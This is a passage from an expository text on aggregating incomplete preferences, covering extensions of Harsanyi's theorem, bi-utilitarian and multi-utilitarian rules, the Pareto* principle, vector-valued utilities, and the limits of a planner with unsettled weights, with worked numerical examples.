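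We still need to find the weights. Every function in U₀ belongs to C₀*, so it is in S or a limit of functions in S. Suppose for now that it is in S. Party i's contribution to the sum is then a combination of functions from Uᵢ with nonnegative weights, plus a constant. The combination equals θᵢuᵢ, where θᵢ is the total weight and uᵢ is a weighted average of the functions, which belongs to Uᵢ because Uᵢ is convex. Adding up the parties' contributions gives the formula.

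In the two-goods example, the first party welcomes every change between the directions (4, −1) and (−3, 2), and the second welcomes every change between (2, −3) and (−1, 4). Both welcome the changes between (4, −1) and (−1, 4). The dual of this smaller cone has edges at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, the same edges as the cone we get by adding a function from each party. When the parties agree on fewer changes, the intersection of their cones is narrower and there is a wider range of functions to choose from for the merged agent.

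### Pareto indifference and negative weights

With complete preferences, weakening the Pareto principle to Pareto indifference has one effect, which is to allow negative weights. With incomplete preferences, it also allows each party to enter the sum twice. Danan and colleagues proved that Pareto indifference holds if and only if every function in U₀ has the form

u₀ = (α₁u₁ − β₁v₁) + … + (αₙuₙ − βₙvₙ) + γ,

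where uᵢ and vᵢ both belong to Uᵢ and the weights α and β are zero or greater. They call this form *bi-utilitarian*.

If party i's preferences are complete, uᵢ and vᵢ are the same function, and the two terms combine into one with weight αᵢ − βᵢ. If party i instead has a set of utility functions, uᵢ and vᵢ can differ, so the terms need not combine. Danan and colleagues illustrate this with intervals in an earlier paper on utility sets. If a party's utility from some lottery can be anywhere from 0 to 1, then twice one value from that interval minus another can be anywhere from −1 to 2.

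An example with four outcomes, A to D, shows that the second term is sometimes necessary. The first party has a single utility function, u₁. The second party's utility set contains u₂ᵃ, u₂ᵇ and all their weighted averages. The merged agent has a single utility function, u₀.

| Outcome | u₀ | u₁ | u₂ᵃ | u₂ᵇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

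No two different lotteries leave both parties indifferent. The second party is indifferent to a change only if the probabilities of A and C stay the same. If they do, the first party is indifferent only if the probability of B also stays the same. Pareto indifference therefore holds trivially, whatever utility function the merged agent has. Its utility function in the table is u₁ + 2u₂ᵃ − u₂ᵇ.

u₀ cannot be written as θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + γ with a single function u₂ from the second party's set. Outcome D requires γ = 0. Outcome B then requires θ₁ = 1, and outcome C requires θ₂ = 1, because every function in the second party's set gives C a utility of 1. For outcome A, the sum is then 1 plus a number between −1 and 1, so it is at most 2, but u₀ gives A a utility of 4. Rescaling the second party's functions would not help, because the sum needs a function that puts A three times as far above D as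 C is, and none of them puts A further above D than C is.

The negative weight makes the merged agent a poor representative of the parties. The first party is indifferent between a coin flip between A and D and a coin flip between B and C, since each gives it an expected utility of 0.5. The second party strictly prefers the flip between B and C, which is equally good according to u₂ᵃ and better according to u₂ᵇ. But the merged agent prefers the flip between A and D, which gives it 2 rather than 1. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* observes, negative weights appear because Pareto indifference permits the merged agent to go against the parties' preferences.

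The proof of this part of the theorem is almost the same as before, but it uses the changes to which each party is indifferent instead of those it welcomes. These changes form a subspace, not just a cone, because a party that is indifferent to a change is also indifferent to its reverse. The dual of this subspace consists of the differences between functions in Cᵢ*, which is why each party appears twice. No technical condition is needed, because sums of subspaces always contain their limits.

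Pareto indifference becomes weaker as the parties' preferences become less complete, because agents with more gaps tend to be indifferent less often. In the two-goods example, a party with any gap is indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries have the same average bundle. Pareto indifference then allows every utility function that is linear in the two goods. The function with w = 0.9, for instance, is 3.5 times the first party's function with w = 0.4 minus 2.5 times its function with w = 0.2. Harsanyi could derive most of the theorem for complete parties from Pareto indifference and establish the signs of the weights afterwards, but for incomplete parties nearly all of the result depends on the Pareto principle.

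### When no exact sum exists

A function in U₀ could be a limit of weighted sums of the parties' functions, plus constants, without being such a sum itself. The proof ignored this possibility, which Danan and colleagues rule out by assuming that the set of all such sums is closed. Without this assumption the theorem can fail, because a sum of closed cones isn't always closed.

Their example again has two parties and four outcomes. Listing the utilities of A, B, C and D in order, the merged agent has u₀ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and the first party has u₁ = (−1, 1, 0, 0). The second party has infinitely many functions of the form

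u₂ = (1, s, t, −1 − s − t), for all s and t with s² + t² ≤ 1.

Suppose that u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + γ. The entries of each of the vectors u₀, u₁ and u₂ sum to zero, so γ = 0. Outcome C requires θ₂t = 1, and outcome D requires θ₂(1 + s + t) = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives θ₂(1 + s) = 0. Since θ₂ cannot be zero, s = −1. Then t = 0, because s² + t² ≤ 1, and this contradicts θ₂t = 1.

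Still, we can get as close to u₀ as we like. With weights of about 49 and 50 and a suitable choice of s and t, the sum is (1, −0.99, 1, −1.01). With weights of about 499 and 500, it is (1, −0.999, 1, −1.001). The weights grow without bound because the second party's set includes (1, −1, 0, 0), which is −u₁. Functions in the set close to −u₁ nearly cancel u₁, and what remains approaches u₀ as the weights grow.

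The merged agent nevertheless satisfies the Pareto principle, because it is indifferent to the only changes that both parties weakly prefer. These changes move equal amounts of probability from C and D to A and B, as in replacing a coin flip between C and D with one between A and B. The second party strictly prefers them, while the first is indifferent. If a complete merged agent had to share the second party's strict preference here, its utilities for A and B would have a larger sum than those for C and D, and every utility function of this kind is an exact sum. So the counterexample depends on a merged agent that ignores one party's strict preference even though the other party is indifferent.

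Danan and colleagues identify two cases in which suitable utility sets always satisfy the condition. In the first, each party's preferences come from finitely many utility functions and their averages. *Generalised Flatness Constants* (2021), a geometry paper, gives the reason: the sum of two finitely generated cones is the cone generated by both lists of functions together, which is always closed. Harsanyi's theorem falls under this case because each party with complete preferences has only one utility function. In the second case, there are at most three outcomes. Utility functions on three outcomes have only two dimensions once we disregard constants, and the geometry paper notes that every closed convex cone in two dimensions is finitely generated. The theorem can therefore fail only if there are at least four outcomes.

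Danan and colleagues point out in a working-paper version of their article that, in this case, the theorem follows directly from Harsanyi's. We can replace each party with several artificial people who have complete preferences, one for each extreme function in the party's utility set. A party weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when all its artificial people do, so the parties are unanimous exactly when the artificial people are. Harsanyi's theorem then gives a weighted sum of the artificial people's utility functions, and we can group the terms by party. In the two-goods example, two parties with incomplete preferences become four artificial people with w = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

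The second case is *minimal agreement*. Roughly, there must be some change that every party welcomes and would still welcome if it were slightly different. For parties with complete preferences, this only requires two lotteries such that everyone strictly prefers the first to the second. Minimal agreement prevents the cancellation in the counterexample. If every function of every party gives some change a positive value, the terms in the sum can't offset one another at that change. The value of the whole sum then limits each weight, so the weights can't grow without bound while the sum converges. In many applications the assumption is harmless, since one disaster that every party wants to avoid is enough. It could fail if a party's preferences leave open that its aims are the exact opposite of another's.

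With two parties, failure requires such opposition. By a lemma in *On reachability and null-controllability of nonstrict convex processes*, the sum of the two dual cones is closed if the only functions f with f in one cone and −f in the other are constants. *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility* (2015) derives the two classical conditions, finitely many generators and a shared interior point, from a single more general one. Even when the condition fails, every function in U₀ is a limit of ordinary weighted sums, so the parties could build an agent with finite weights whose utility function is as close to that function as they like.

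### How much do the weights reveal?

When the parties have complete preferences and we have fixed the scale of their utility functions, the merged agent's preferences often determine the weights. In the two-goods example with parties at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, a merged agent with w = 0.5 must give them equal weight. But when the parties have utility sets, different weights can produce the same merged agent. If the first party's set runs from w = 0.2 to w = 0.4 and the second's from w = 0.6 to w = 0.8, all three rows of the table describe the same merged agent, with w = 0.5.

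| First party's function | First party's weight | Second party's function | Second party's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | 1/4 | w = 0.6 | 3/4 |
| w = 0.3 | 1/2 | w = 0.7 | 1/2 |
| w = 0.4 | 3/4 | w = 0.8 | 1/4 |

The second party has three times as much influence as the first party in the first row, and a third as much in the last row. The merged agent would make the same choices under each description, so its preferences can't settle which is right. In the lecture slides *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) describes identifying the weights as an even more severe problem here than in Harsanyi's theorem.

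The preferences of the parties and the merged agent still limit how much weight each party can have, though the range of possible weights is wider when the parties' preferences are less complete. At w = 0.5, the first party's weight must be between a quarter and three quarters. At w = 0.75, it can be at most an eighth, whichever utility functions we pick. Agreeing only on weights would likewise leave the merged agent's preferences open, since equal weights are compatible with any w from 0.4 to 0.6.

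When U₀ contains more than one function, there is a further complication. One might hope to describe the merged agent in two independent steps, by first choosing a set of acceptable weights and then a set of acceptable functions for each party, and letting U₀ contain every combination. This works if the merged agent is complete or if all the parties are, but not always. Take the parties from the first four-outcome example, and suppose that the merged agent's utility set consists of

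¾u₁ + ¼u₂ᵃ, ¼u₁ + ¾u₂ᵇ

and all weighted averages of the two. Every function in this set is a sum with positive weights, so the Pareto principle holds. But the set does not contain ¾u₁ + ¼u₂ᵇ, which combines the weights of the first function with the second party's choice from the other. That sum gives B a utility of 0.75 and A a utility of 0.5. The only function in U₀ that gives B a utility of 0.75 gives A a utility of 1.

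The second party's weight is thus a quarter when it evaluates lotteries by u₂ᵃ and three quarters when it evaluates them by u₂ᵇ. If the utility set represents a party's unknown but definite preferences, the party's influence depends on what it turns out to want. The Pareto principle allows this because it applies only where the parties agree.

The weights don't depend on which utility functions are used if one asks for a rule that covers every possible combination of utility sets, rather than a single merger. Danan and colleagues look for such a rule in their earlier paper, as Mongin did for single utility functions. They require that the merged agent's utilities for any two options depend only on the parties' utilities for those two options. Together with the Pareto principle, this yields a unique set of weights that is the same for all combinations. But the rule must use every function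 of every party that receives any weight, so the merged agent can't be more decided than those parties are. Danan and colleagues leave open whether a weaker requirement would keep the weights independent of the functions and still let the merged agent use only some of the functions.

### Dropping continuity

Continuity excludes agents for whom one thing matters infinitely more than another. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) gives the example of a person who values fame, love and money. She has a preference gap between one unit of fame and one unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one of the other. Money matters to her only as a tiebreaker, so no amount of it would make up for the slightest loss of fame or love. No set of ordinary utility functions can represent her preferences.

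Continuity is also a more demanding assumption for agents with gaps than for complete agents. If a complete agent with continuous preferences strictly prefers one bundle to another, it still does after a small enough change in either. An agent whose w ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 strictly prefers (3, 8) to (0, 10), but the slightest worsening of (3, 8) creates a gap between them.

McCarthy and colleagues therefore assume neither continuity nor completeness. They keep independence, transitivity and reflexivity, and give each agent a single utility function whose values are vectors instead of numbers. The vectors belong to a *partially ordered vector space*, where we can add vectors and multiply them by numbers, but some pairs may be unranked. The ranking of two vectors must stay the same when we add a third vector to both or multiply both by the same positive number.

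A utility set with two functions fits this scheme. We write the two utilities of a lottery as a pair, and rank one pair above another if neither entry is lower and at least one is higher. For the person in the example, the utility of a bundle is a list of three numbers: ⅔ of the fame plus ⅓ of the love, ⅓ of the fame plus ⅔ of the love, and the money. She compares the first two numbers by the same rule as for pairs, and considers the third only if the bundles match on both. The first two numbers are ⅔ and ⅓ for one unit of fame, and ⅓ and ⅔ for one unit of love, so neither ranks above the other.

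For finitely many parties with utility functions f₁, …, fₙ of this kind, Pareto indifference holds if and only if some function of the form

f₀ = L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + … + Lₙfₙ

represents the merged agent's preferences. Each Lᵢ is a linear map, which turns the vectors of party i into vectors in the merged agent's space. These maps take the place of Harsanyi's weights, since multiplying by a number is the simplest kind of linear map. Stronger conditions on the merged agent correspond to stronger conditions on the maps:

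| Condition on the merged agent | Condition on the maps |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | They are linear. |
| Also the Pareto principle | They never turn an improvement for a party into a loss or a gap. |
| Also a strict preference whenever some party has one and all the others weakly agree | They turn every strict improvement for a party into a strict improvement. |
| Also no weak preference for q over p when one party has a gap between p and q and all the others weakly prefer p | They preserve each party's gaps as well as its rankings. |

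The last condition is new with this theorem and adds nothing when preferences are complete. It implies, for example, that if one party has a gap between two lotteries and all the others are indifferent, the merged agent must also have a gap between them.

If all four conditions hold, we can choose the parties' utility functions so that their values lie in the same vector space and the merged agent's utility is their unweighted sum. Because this is a sum of vectors, much depends on how we write the vectors, even though the formula looks closer to utilitarianism than Harsanyi's result does. In the two-goods example, let u(w) be the utility function with weight w on the first good. The first party's utility is the pair (u(0.2), u(0.4)), and the second party's is (u(0.6), u(0.8)).

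If we add the pairs in this order, we get u(0.2) + u(0.6) and u(0.4) + u(0.8). These are twice the functions with w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, so the merged agent is undecided between these values. But the order within a pair doesn't affect a party's preferences, so we could also reverse the second pair. Both sums are then twice the function with w = 0.5, and the merged agent is complete. We could also use lists of four numbers, with the first party's pair followed by two zeros and two zeros followed by the second party's pair. Their sum lists all four functions side by side, and the merged agent prefers a lottery only if both parties do. All three merged agents meet the four conditions, and each one's utility is the sum of the parties' utilities in the same sense, even though the third agent never trades one party's loss for another's gain.

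The theorem of Danan and colleagues covers the same three merged agents, but its formula lists the functions that each merged agent uses. The more general theorem of McCarthy and colleagues leaves this information implicit in the choice of space. However, they need no closedness condition, and their main proofs use only basic linear algebra, because they can construct the merged agent's space to fit its preferences.

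Their theorem also allows infinitely many parties, as when a policy affects an unlimited number of future generations. An infinite sum of utilities may not exist, so they replace it with a linear map that agrees with ordinary addition whenever only finitely many parties have a nonzero utility. If we divide the population into two groups, the total is still the sum of the groups' contributions. For example, suppose the parties are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each has a utility between 0 and 1, and the merged agent maximizes their average, in which each party has the same infinitesimal weight. A gain for one party then makes an outcome better, but infinitely less so than the same gain for everyone. This agent meets all four conditions but violates continuity. An ordinary sum is enough if, in each lottery, only finitely many people have any chance of existing. Danan and colleagues can also handle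 infinitely many parties, by treating them as a single party with all their utility functions, but they still assume continuity and finitely many outcomes.

The general result depends on the freedom to choose the merged agent's space. A utility function already fixed for the merged agent need not be a sum of the required kind. For example, suppose that outcomes are numbers, that one party wants the number to be high and the other wants it to be low, and that the merged agent does not rank any two different numbers. We could represent the merged agent by the number itself, in a space where no two different numbers are ranked. To write this as a sum of the required kind, we would have to map a gain for either party to a vector that ranks at least as high as zero. Only zero does in this space, so both maps would turn everything into zero and the sum would be constant. If we choose the space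 of pairs instead, the pair consisting of the number and its negative represents the merged agent correctly, and it is the sum of a term for each party.

McCarthy and colleagues add a condition, *domain richness*, to guarantee a sum for every choice of the merged agent's utility function. It requires that any combination of gains and losses for the parties occur, up to scale, as the difference between two available lotteries. The two opposed parties violate it because they can never both gain. The condition is stronger than it looks when there are infinitely many parties. The example of the infinitesimal shares violates it because all utilities there lie between 0 and 1, so no two lotteries can differ, even up to scale, by a gain of 1 for the first party, 2 for the second, 3 for the third and so on.

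## Must the merged agent have incomplete preferences too?

The Pareto principle alone does not require the merged agent to have incomplete preferences. Parties with incomplete preferences can form a complete agent, such as the one with w = 0.5 in the two-goods example. Complete parties can also form an incomplete agent. For instance, parties with w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 can form an agent whose w ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, which prefers one bundle to another only when both parties do. Danan and colleagues point out that this is the extreme case, in which the merged agent has only the preferences that the principle requires.

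The Pareto principle requires the merged agent to keep every preference that all the parties share, but the agent may add others. If the principle leaves two options unranked, the agent can rank them either way, even when none of the parties ranks them. To rule this out, we need a unanimity condition that also applies when some of the parties are undecided.

### Preferences that no party has

Suppose some voters think policy A is better than policy B, and the rest can't compare the two. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the undecided voters don't weakly prefer A. Still, the voters agree in that none of them thinks B is at least as good as A. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, the economists Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura examine what follows if the merged agent must respect this agreement too. Their Pareto* principle requires that if no party weakly prefers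 lottery p to lottery q, neither does the merged agent.

If a party has complete preferences, not weakly preferring p to q is the same as strictly preferring q to p. So when everyone has complete preferences, the Pareto* principle only requires the merged agent to share the parties' unanimous strict preferences. When some preferences are incomplete, Pareto* is a separate condition from that requirement.

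For example, suppose the parties with w from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8 can trade five units of the second good for three of the first. The first party rejects the trade, because it would lose 1.8 units of utility even at w = 0.4. The second party has a gap, because it would lose 0.2 at w = 0.6 and gain 1.4 at w = 0.8. A merged agent with w = 0.7 would gain 0.6 and accept. The Pareto principle allows this because 0.7 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, but Pareto* doesn't, because neither party weakly prefers the trade.

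### What must the merged agent keep?

The main theorem of the paper assumes finitely many outcomes and utility sets that are closed, bounded and free of constant functions. It also assumes a *no-conflict pair*, which is a pair of outcomes such that every utility function of every party gives the first a higher utility than the second. In the two-goods example, (1, 1) and (0, 0) are such a pair. Under these assumptions, Pareto* holds if and only if, for every combination u₁, …, uₙ of one function from each party's set, the merged agent's utility set U₀ contains a function of the form

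u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where the weights θ are zero or greater and at least one is positive.

The formula is the same as in the theorem for the Pareto principle, but the roles of the parties and the merged agent are reversed. The Pareto principle limits how large the merged agent's utility set can be, since every merged function must come from some combination of the parties' functions. Pareto* limits how small the set can be, because every combination must lead to some merged function.

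The condition is sufficient. If no party weakly prefers p to q, each party has a utility function that gives q more expected utility than p. U₀ contains a weighted sum of these functions, and this sum also gives q more expected utility, so the merged agent does not weakly prefer p to q.

The other direction also uses a separation argument. Suppose U₀ contains no match for some combination u₁, …, uₙ. All sums of these functions with nonnegative weights, plus constants, form one cone, and all positive multiples of the functions in U₀, plus constants, form another. The two cones have no nonconstant function in common, so a hyperplane separates them. This gives a vector d, with one entry per outcome and entries that sum to zero, whose product with each of u₁, …, uₙ is positive and whose product with every function in U₀ is zero or negative. Adding a small multiple of d to the lottery that gives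 every outcome the same probability produces a new lottery. Every party has a function that makes the new lottery better than the old one, so no party weakly prefers the old one. But the merged agent does, which violates Pareto*.

The no-conflict pair ensures that the products with the parties' functions are strictly positive. Without it, the theorem can fail. If one party's utility function is u and the other's is −u, then for any p and q, at least one of them weakly prefers p to q. Pareto* therefore never applies, and the merged agent may have a utility function unrelated to u.

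The theorem implies that if every party's utility set contains the same function u, up to scale, then the merged agent's set must contain it too, because a weighted sum of copies of u is again u up to scale. If the parties share their whole utility set, the merged agent must have exactly that set, because Pareto* rules out removing any function and the Pareto principle rules out adding any.

If people have complete preferences and all share the same utility function, Harsanyi's theorem implies that they can only form an agent with that function. If they all share the same incomplete preferences, the Pareto principle alone doesn't guarantee that the merged agent will share them too. For example, a hundred people who all find any w from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable could form an agent with w = 0.6, which has definite preferences about trades on which all hundred are undecided.

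### Disagreement and shared indecision

In the two-goods example, a weighted sum of a function with weight w₁ and one with weight w₂ has a weight between the two. So for every w₁ in the first party's range and every w₂ in the second's, Pareto* requires the merged range to include a value from w₁ to w₂.

If the parties' ranges are 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8, the most restrictive combination is w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.6. Any value from 0.4 to 0.6 lies between w₁ and w₂ in every combination, so a complete merged agent with w = 0.5 satisfies both the Pareto principle and Pareto*.

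Now suppose that the ranges are 0.2–0.6 and 0.4–0.8. We can then pick the same value for both parties, such as 0.45, and the merged range must contain it because no other value lies between the two picks. The same holds for every value from 0.4 to 0.6, and containing these values is also sufficient. For instance, both parties are undecided about exchanging the goods one for one, so the merged agent must be too.

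The merged agent may thus settle a disagreement between the parties, but it must keep any indecision they share. The first case changes gradually into the second as the parties' ranges get closer. If the ranges were 0.2–0.49 and 0.51–0.8, a complete merged agent could only have a w from 0.49 to 0.51. If they met at 0.5, only that value would be left, and if they overlapped, no single value would be enough.

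A third party can change this. If a party with complete preferences and w = 0.5 joins the two whose ranges overlap, the merged agent may again be complete with w = 0.5. The third party then shares every preference the merged agent has, which is all that Pareto* requires. In a large group, one member with complete preferences is enough to allow the merged agent to have complete preferences, even if everyone else is undecided about the same options.

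The paper also considers two conditions weaker than Pareto*. *Non-reversal* requires that if all parties strictly prefer p to q, the merged agent does not weakly prefer q to p. If we represent each agent by functions that all respect its strict preferences, non-reversal holds exactly when some merged function is a weighted sum of some combination of the parties' functions. *Pareto incomparability* requires that if every party has a gap between p and q, so does the merged agent. It follows from applying Pareto* in both directions. The table shows what each condition requires of the merged agent's range in the two cases.

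| Condition | Parties at 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 | Parties at 0.2–0.6 and 0.4–0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto principle | It lies within 0.2–0.8. | It lies within 0.2–0.8. |
| Pareto* | It contains some value from 0.4 to 0.6. | It contains every value from 0.4 to 0.6. |
| Non-reversal | It contains some value strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. | It contains some value strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. |
| Pareto incomparability | No requirement | It contains every value from 0.4 to 0.6. |

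Pareto incomparability requires nothing in the first case because there is no pair of options that both parties are unable to rank. The first party is undecided when it would get between 1.5 and 4 units of the first good for each unit of the second good it gives up, while the second party is undecided when it would get between a quarter and two thirds of a unit. But if no party can rank even one particular pair of options, Pareto incomparability and Pareto* each rule out a complete merged agent.

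With a third good, such pairs can exist even if the parties' ranges for w don't overlap. Suppose outcomes are amounts (g, h, k) of three goods and utility functions have the form wg + (1−w)h + vk. The first party's w is again from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second's from 0.6 to 0.8, and both find any v from 1 to 2 reasonable. The bundle (3, 3, 0) has utility 3 whatever w and v are, while (0, 0, 2) has utility 2v, which ranges from 2 to 4. Neither party can rank the two bundles, so under Pareto* the merged agent can't either. It may still settle on w = 0.5, as long as it keeps the whole range from 1 to 2 for v.

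The parties don't have to agree about v either. If the second party's v instead ranges from 3 to 4, both parties still have a gap over trading five units of the first good for one of the third. This trade is worth v − 5w, which ranges from −1 to 1 for each of them.

We can see why this is typical by plotting each utility function as a point with coordinates w and v, so that each party occupies a region of the plane. A trade corresponds to a straight line, with the functions that favour it on one side and those that oppose it on the other, and a party is undecided when the line cuts through its region. We can always draw a line that cuts through two parties' regions unless both regions lie on the same line, as they do when there are only two goods. With three or more goods, two parties with gaps therefore almost always share some of them, and a complete merged agent then violates Pareto*.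 With three parties, there may be no line that cuts through all three regions. Shared gaps therefore become rarer with more parties and more common with more goods.

### One rule for all parties

People who write a constitution or agree on a procedure for merging need one rule that works whatever the parties turn out to want. In their earlier paper, Danan and colleagues studied rules that satisfy the Pareto principle and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the merged agent's utilities for two options depend only on the parties' utilities for those two. This requirement is distinct from the independence axiom.

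If there are at least three outcomes, a rule satisfies both conditions exactly when there is a fixed set of weights and constants such that the merged utility set is always the union of

θ₁U₁ + θ₂U₂ + … + θₙUₙ + γ

over all (θ, γ) in that set. The weights are nonnegative, and the sum of the sets U₁, …, Uₙ contains every sum of one function from each. Danan and colleagues call such rules *multi-utilitarian*. If we also require that complete parties always get a complete merged agent, only one list of weights remains, and the rule is simply utilitarian.

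With equal weights, parties with the ranges 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 merge into an agent with the range 0.4–0.6. If the first party's share of the weight can be anything from a quarter to three quarters, the merged range widens to 0.3–0.7. Utilitarian rules thus give the least indeterminate results in this class, but the result is a single function only if every party with a positive weight has complete preferences. The merged agent never becomes more decided because a party becomes less decided.

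Because these rules use every combination of the parties' functions, they satisfy Pareto* unless they give every party zero weight. They also produce wider ranges than Pareto* requires. If two parties' ranges don't overlap, Pareto* allows the merged agent to have the single value w = 0.5. If the ranges are 0.2–0.6 and 0.4–0.8, Pareto* allows a merged range of 0.4–0.6, whereas equal weights give 0.3–0.7.

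A rule can't avoid this by picking a representative function from each party's set, such as one in the middle, because under the two conditions the merged agent's possible utilities for an option depend only on the parties' possible utilities for that same option. A rule that picks midpoints would therefore have to pick them separately for each option. Suppose a party's possible utilities for A and B are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or any weighted average of these. A and B can each have any utility from 0 to 1, so both have the midpoint 0.5. A coin flip between them can have any utility from 0 to 0.5, so its midpoint is 0.25. But an expected utility function that gives both options 0.5 must also give the coin flip 0.5.

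Danan later proved that no other way of picking functions works either, even if independence of irrelevant alternatives applies only to the merged agent's preference between two options. Any rule that satisfies this condition and Pareto indifference, and always gives the merged agent complete preferences that satisfy the independence axiom, must make that agent indifferent between all options.

Danan sketches the proof in the slides. It first shows that the merged agent's preference between x and y depends only on each party's range of possible utility differences between them, and that the agent keeps its preference when these ranges narrow. For any x and y, we can widen every party's range until it is symmetric around zero. Exchanging x and y then leaves all the ranges unchanged, so a merged agent with complete preferences must be indifferent between them. It remains indifferent when we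 narrow the ranges again, so it has no strict preferences.

One solution is to accept an incomplete merged agent, as multi-utilitarian rules do. Another is to keep completeness and give up the independence axiom, for instance by evaluating each option at every party's lowest possible utility. With equal weights and the ranges 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8, the bundle (10, 0) has a value of 4, the average of 2 and 6. The bundle (0, 10) also has a value of 4, but a coin flip between them has a value of 5, so the merged agent would strictly prefer the flip to either bundle. Danan also describes a two-stage procedure, in which the merged agent follows the incomplete ranking where it can and uses the complete one only when the incomplete ranking does not rank the options.

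Danan and colleagues left open a compromise in which a weaker condition would let the merged agent discard some of the parties' functions but keep its weights fixed. Danan's later work shows that a complete merged agent is impossible even if independence of irrelevant alternatives applies only when all parties but one are indifferent to everything, provided Pareto indifference is strengthened slightly. The compromise would remove only some of the gaps in the merged agent's preferences, so it may still be possible.

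### Should the merged agent settle what the parties cannot?

The argument for Pareto* is strongest when the utility sets represent an observer's ignorance. Suppose that the parties' ranges for w are 0.2–0.6 and 0.4–0.8, that both in fact have w = 0.4, and that the observer builds a complete merged agent with w = 0.5. This agent will give up five units of the second good for six of the first, which lowers each party's utility by 0.6. Pareto* prevents such mistakes by ruling out any merged preference that all the parties might turn out to oppose. If the ranges are instead 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8, w = 0.5 carries no such risk, because it always lies between the parties' true weights.

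If the parties are truly undecided, there are no hidden preferences for the merged agent to violate, so the argument must be that indecision itself deserves respect. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, compare it to abstaining in an election. People who withhold judgment may have reasons, and those reasons are relevant to a collective decision. But someone who can't choose between two restaurants is often glad to let a friend choose. The parties might likewise want a merged agent that is more decided than they are, and Pareto* would forbid this even if they all agreed to it in advance.

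Pareto* also has a problem with how it combines the parties' functions. In an example from the same paper, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. It would give Ann a utility of 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. The status quo gives both zero. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 0.2, Bob expects to gain 10. Neither weakly prefers the status quo, so under Pareto* the merged agent can't either, even though the reform lowers the sum of their utilities by 40 in both states.

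Their agreement is spurious, because it depends on Ann using one probability and Bob another, and the two can't both be right. Kurata and Nakamura proved that when probabilities are imprecise in this way, Pareto* usually forces the merged agent to take its tastes from a single party. A similar problem can arise with goods if, for example, both parties would value firewood more in a cold winter. A combination that assumes a cold winter for one and a mild winter for the other describes no possible situation. Requiring the merged agent to respect every combination makes sense only if the parties' functions can vary independently.

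In other cases, Pareto* is too weak to prevent the merged agent from inventing preferences. Suppose that one party can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, and all the others are indifferent between these careers. The indifferent parties weakly prefer each career to the other, so Pareto* doesn't apply, and the merged agent may strictly prefer the clarinet although no party does. McCarthy and colleagues' fourth condition rules this out by requiring the merged agent to have a gap whenever one party does and everyone else is indifferent. Anyone who supports Pareto* because they think a planner should not invent preferences has a reason to accept this condition too. In a society where people are often undecided about matters that concern only themselves, the condition gives the merged agent gaps almost everywhere.

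How much this matters depends partly on how often the merged agent would be left without guidance. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, shows that if individuals have incomplete preferences and a planner relies on unanimity alone, nearly every way of distributing goods can be optimal. An optimal distribution remains optimal even after a factory starts to pollute slightly. A merged agent with incomplete preferences may also be exploitable through a series of trades. But Mandler doubts that it would be a convincing remedy for planners to make the judgments that individuals couldn't make for themselves, and argues that this is often unnecessary.

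For example, suppose that two people share ten loaves of bread and ten books. Each gets a utility of √f from f loaves and √k from k books, but neither has settled how to weigh bread against books. The planner counts equal gains in utility from bread equally for both people, and does the same for books. Each of the planner's utility functions then has the form

a(√f₁ + √f₂) + b(√k₁ + √k₂),

where a and b are positive and their ratio is unsettled. Whatever the ratio is, the maximum is at five loaves and five books each. The planner has gaps between many other divisions but strictly prefers this one to all of them. Mandler proves that there is a unique best distribution whenever the utilities for each group of goods are strictly concave and depend only on the goods in that group.

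This solution can conflict with the Pareto principle. If the first person's lowest reasonable weight for bread relative to books is higher than the second person's highest, both would gain if the first traded some books for some of the second's bread, but the planner would still insist on the equal division. If their ranges of reasonable weights overlap, no such trade exists. Mandler shows more generally that the conflict disappears once individual preferences are incomplete enough.

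## Do Pareto and independence hold up once preferences are incomplete?

All the aggregation theorems so far assume independence and some version of the Pareto principle for lotteries. When preferences are incomplete, both assumptions can conflict with another plausible principle, which Lederman calls *negative dominance*: an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

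This is hardly controversial for complete agents. If such an agent doesn't strictly prefer any outcome of p to any outcome of q, it finds even the worst outcome of q at least as good as the best outcome of p, so it has no reason to prefer p. But an agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank the outcomes of p against those of q, and it can then still prefer p. For example, the agent with w from 0.4 to 0.6 prefers a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to a sure (4.9, 4.9).

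| Option | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.5 | Utility at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| (0, 10) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Coin flip between them | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (4.9, 4.9) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The agent strictly prefers the coin flip, although it has a gap between (4.9, 4.9) and each prize.

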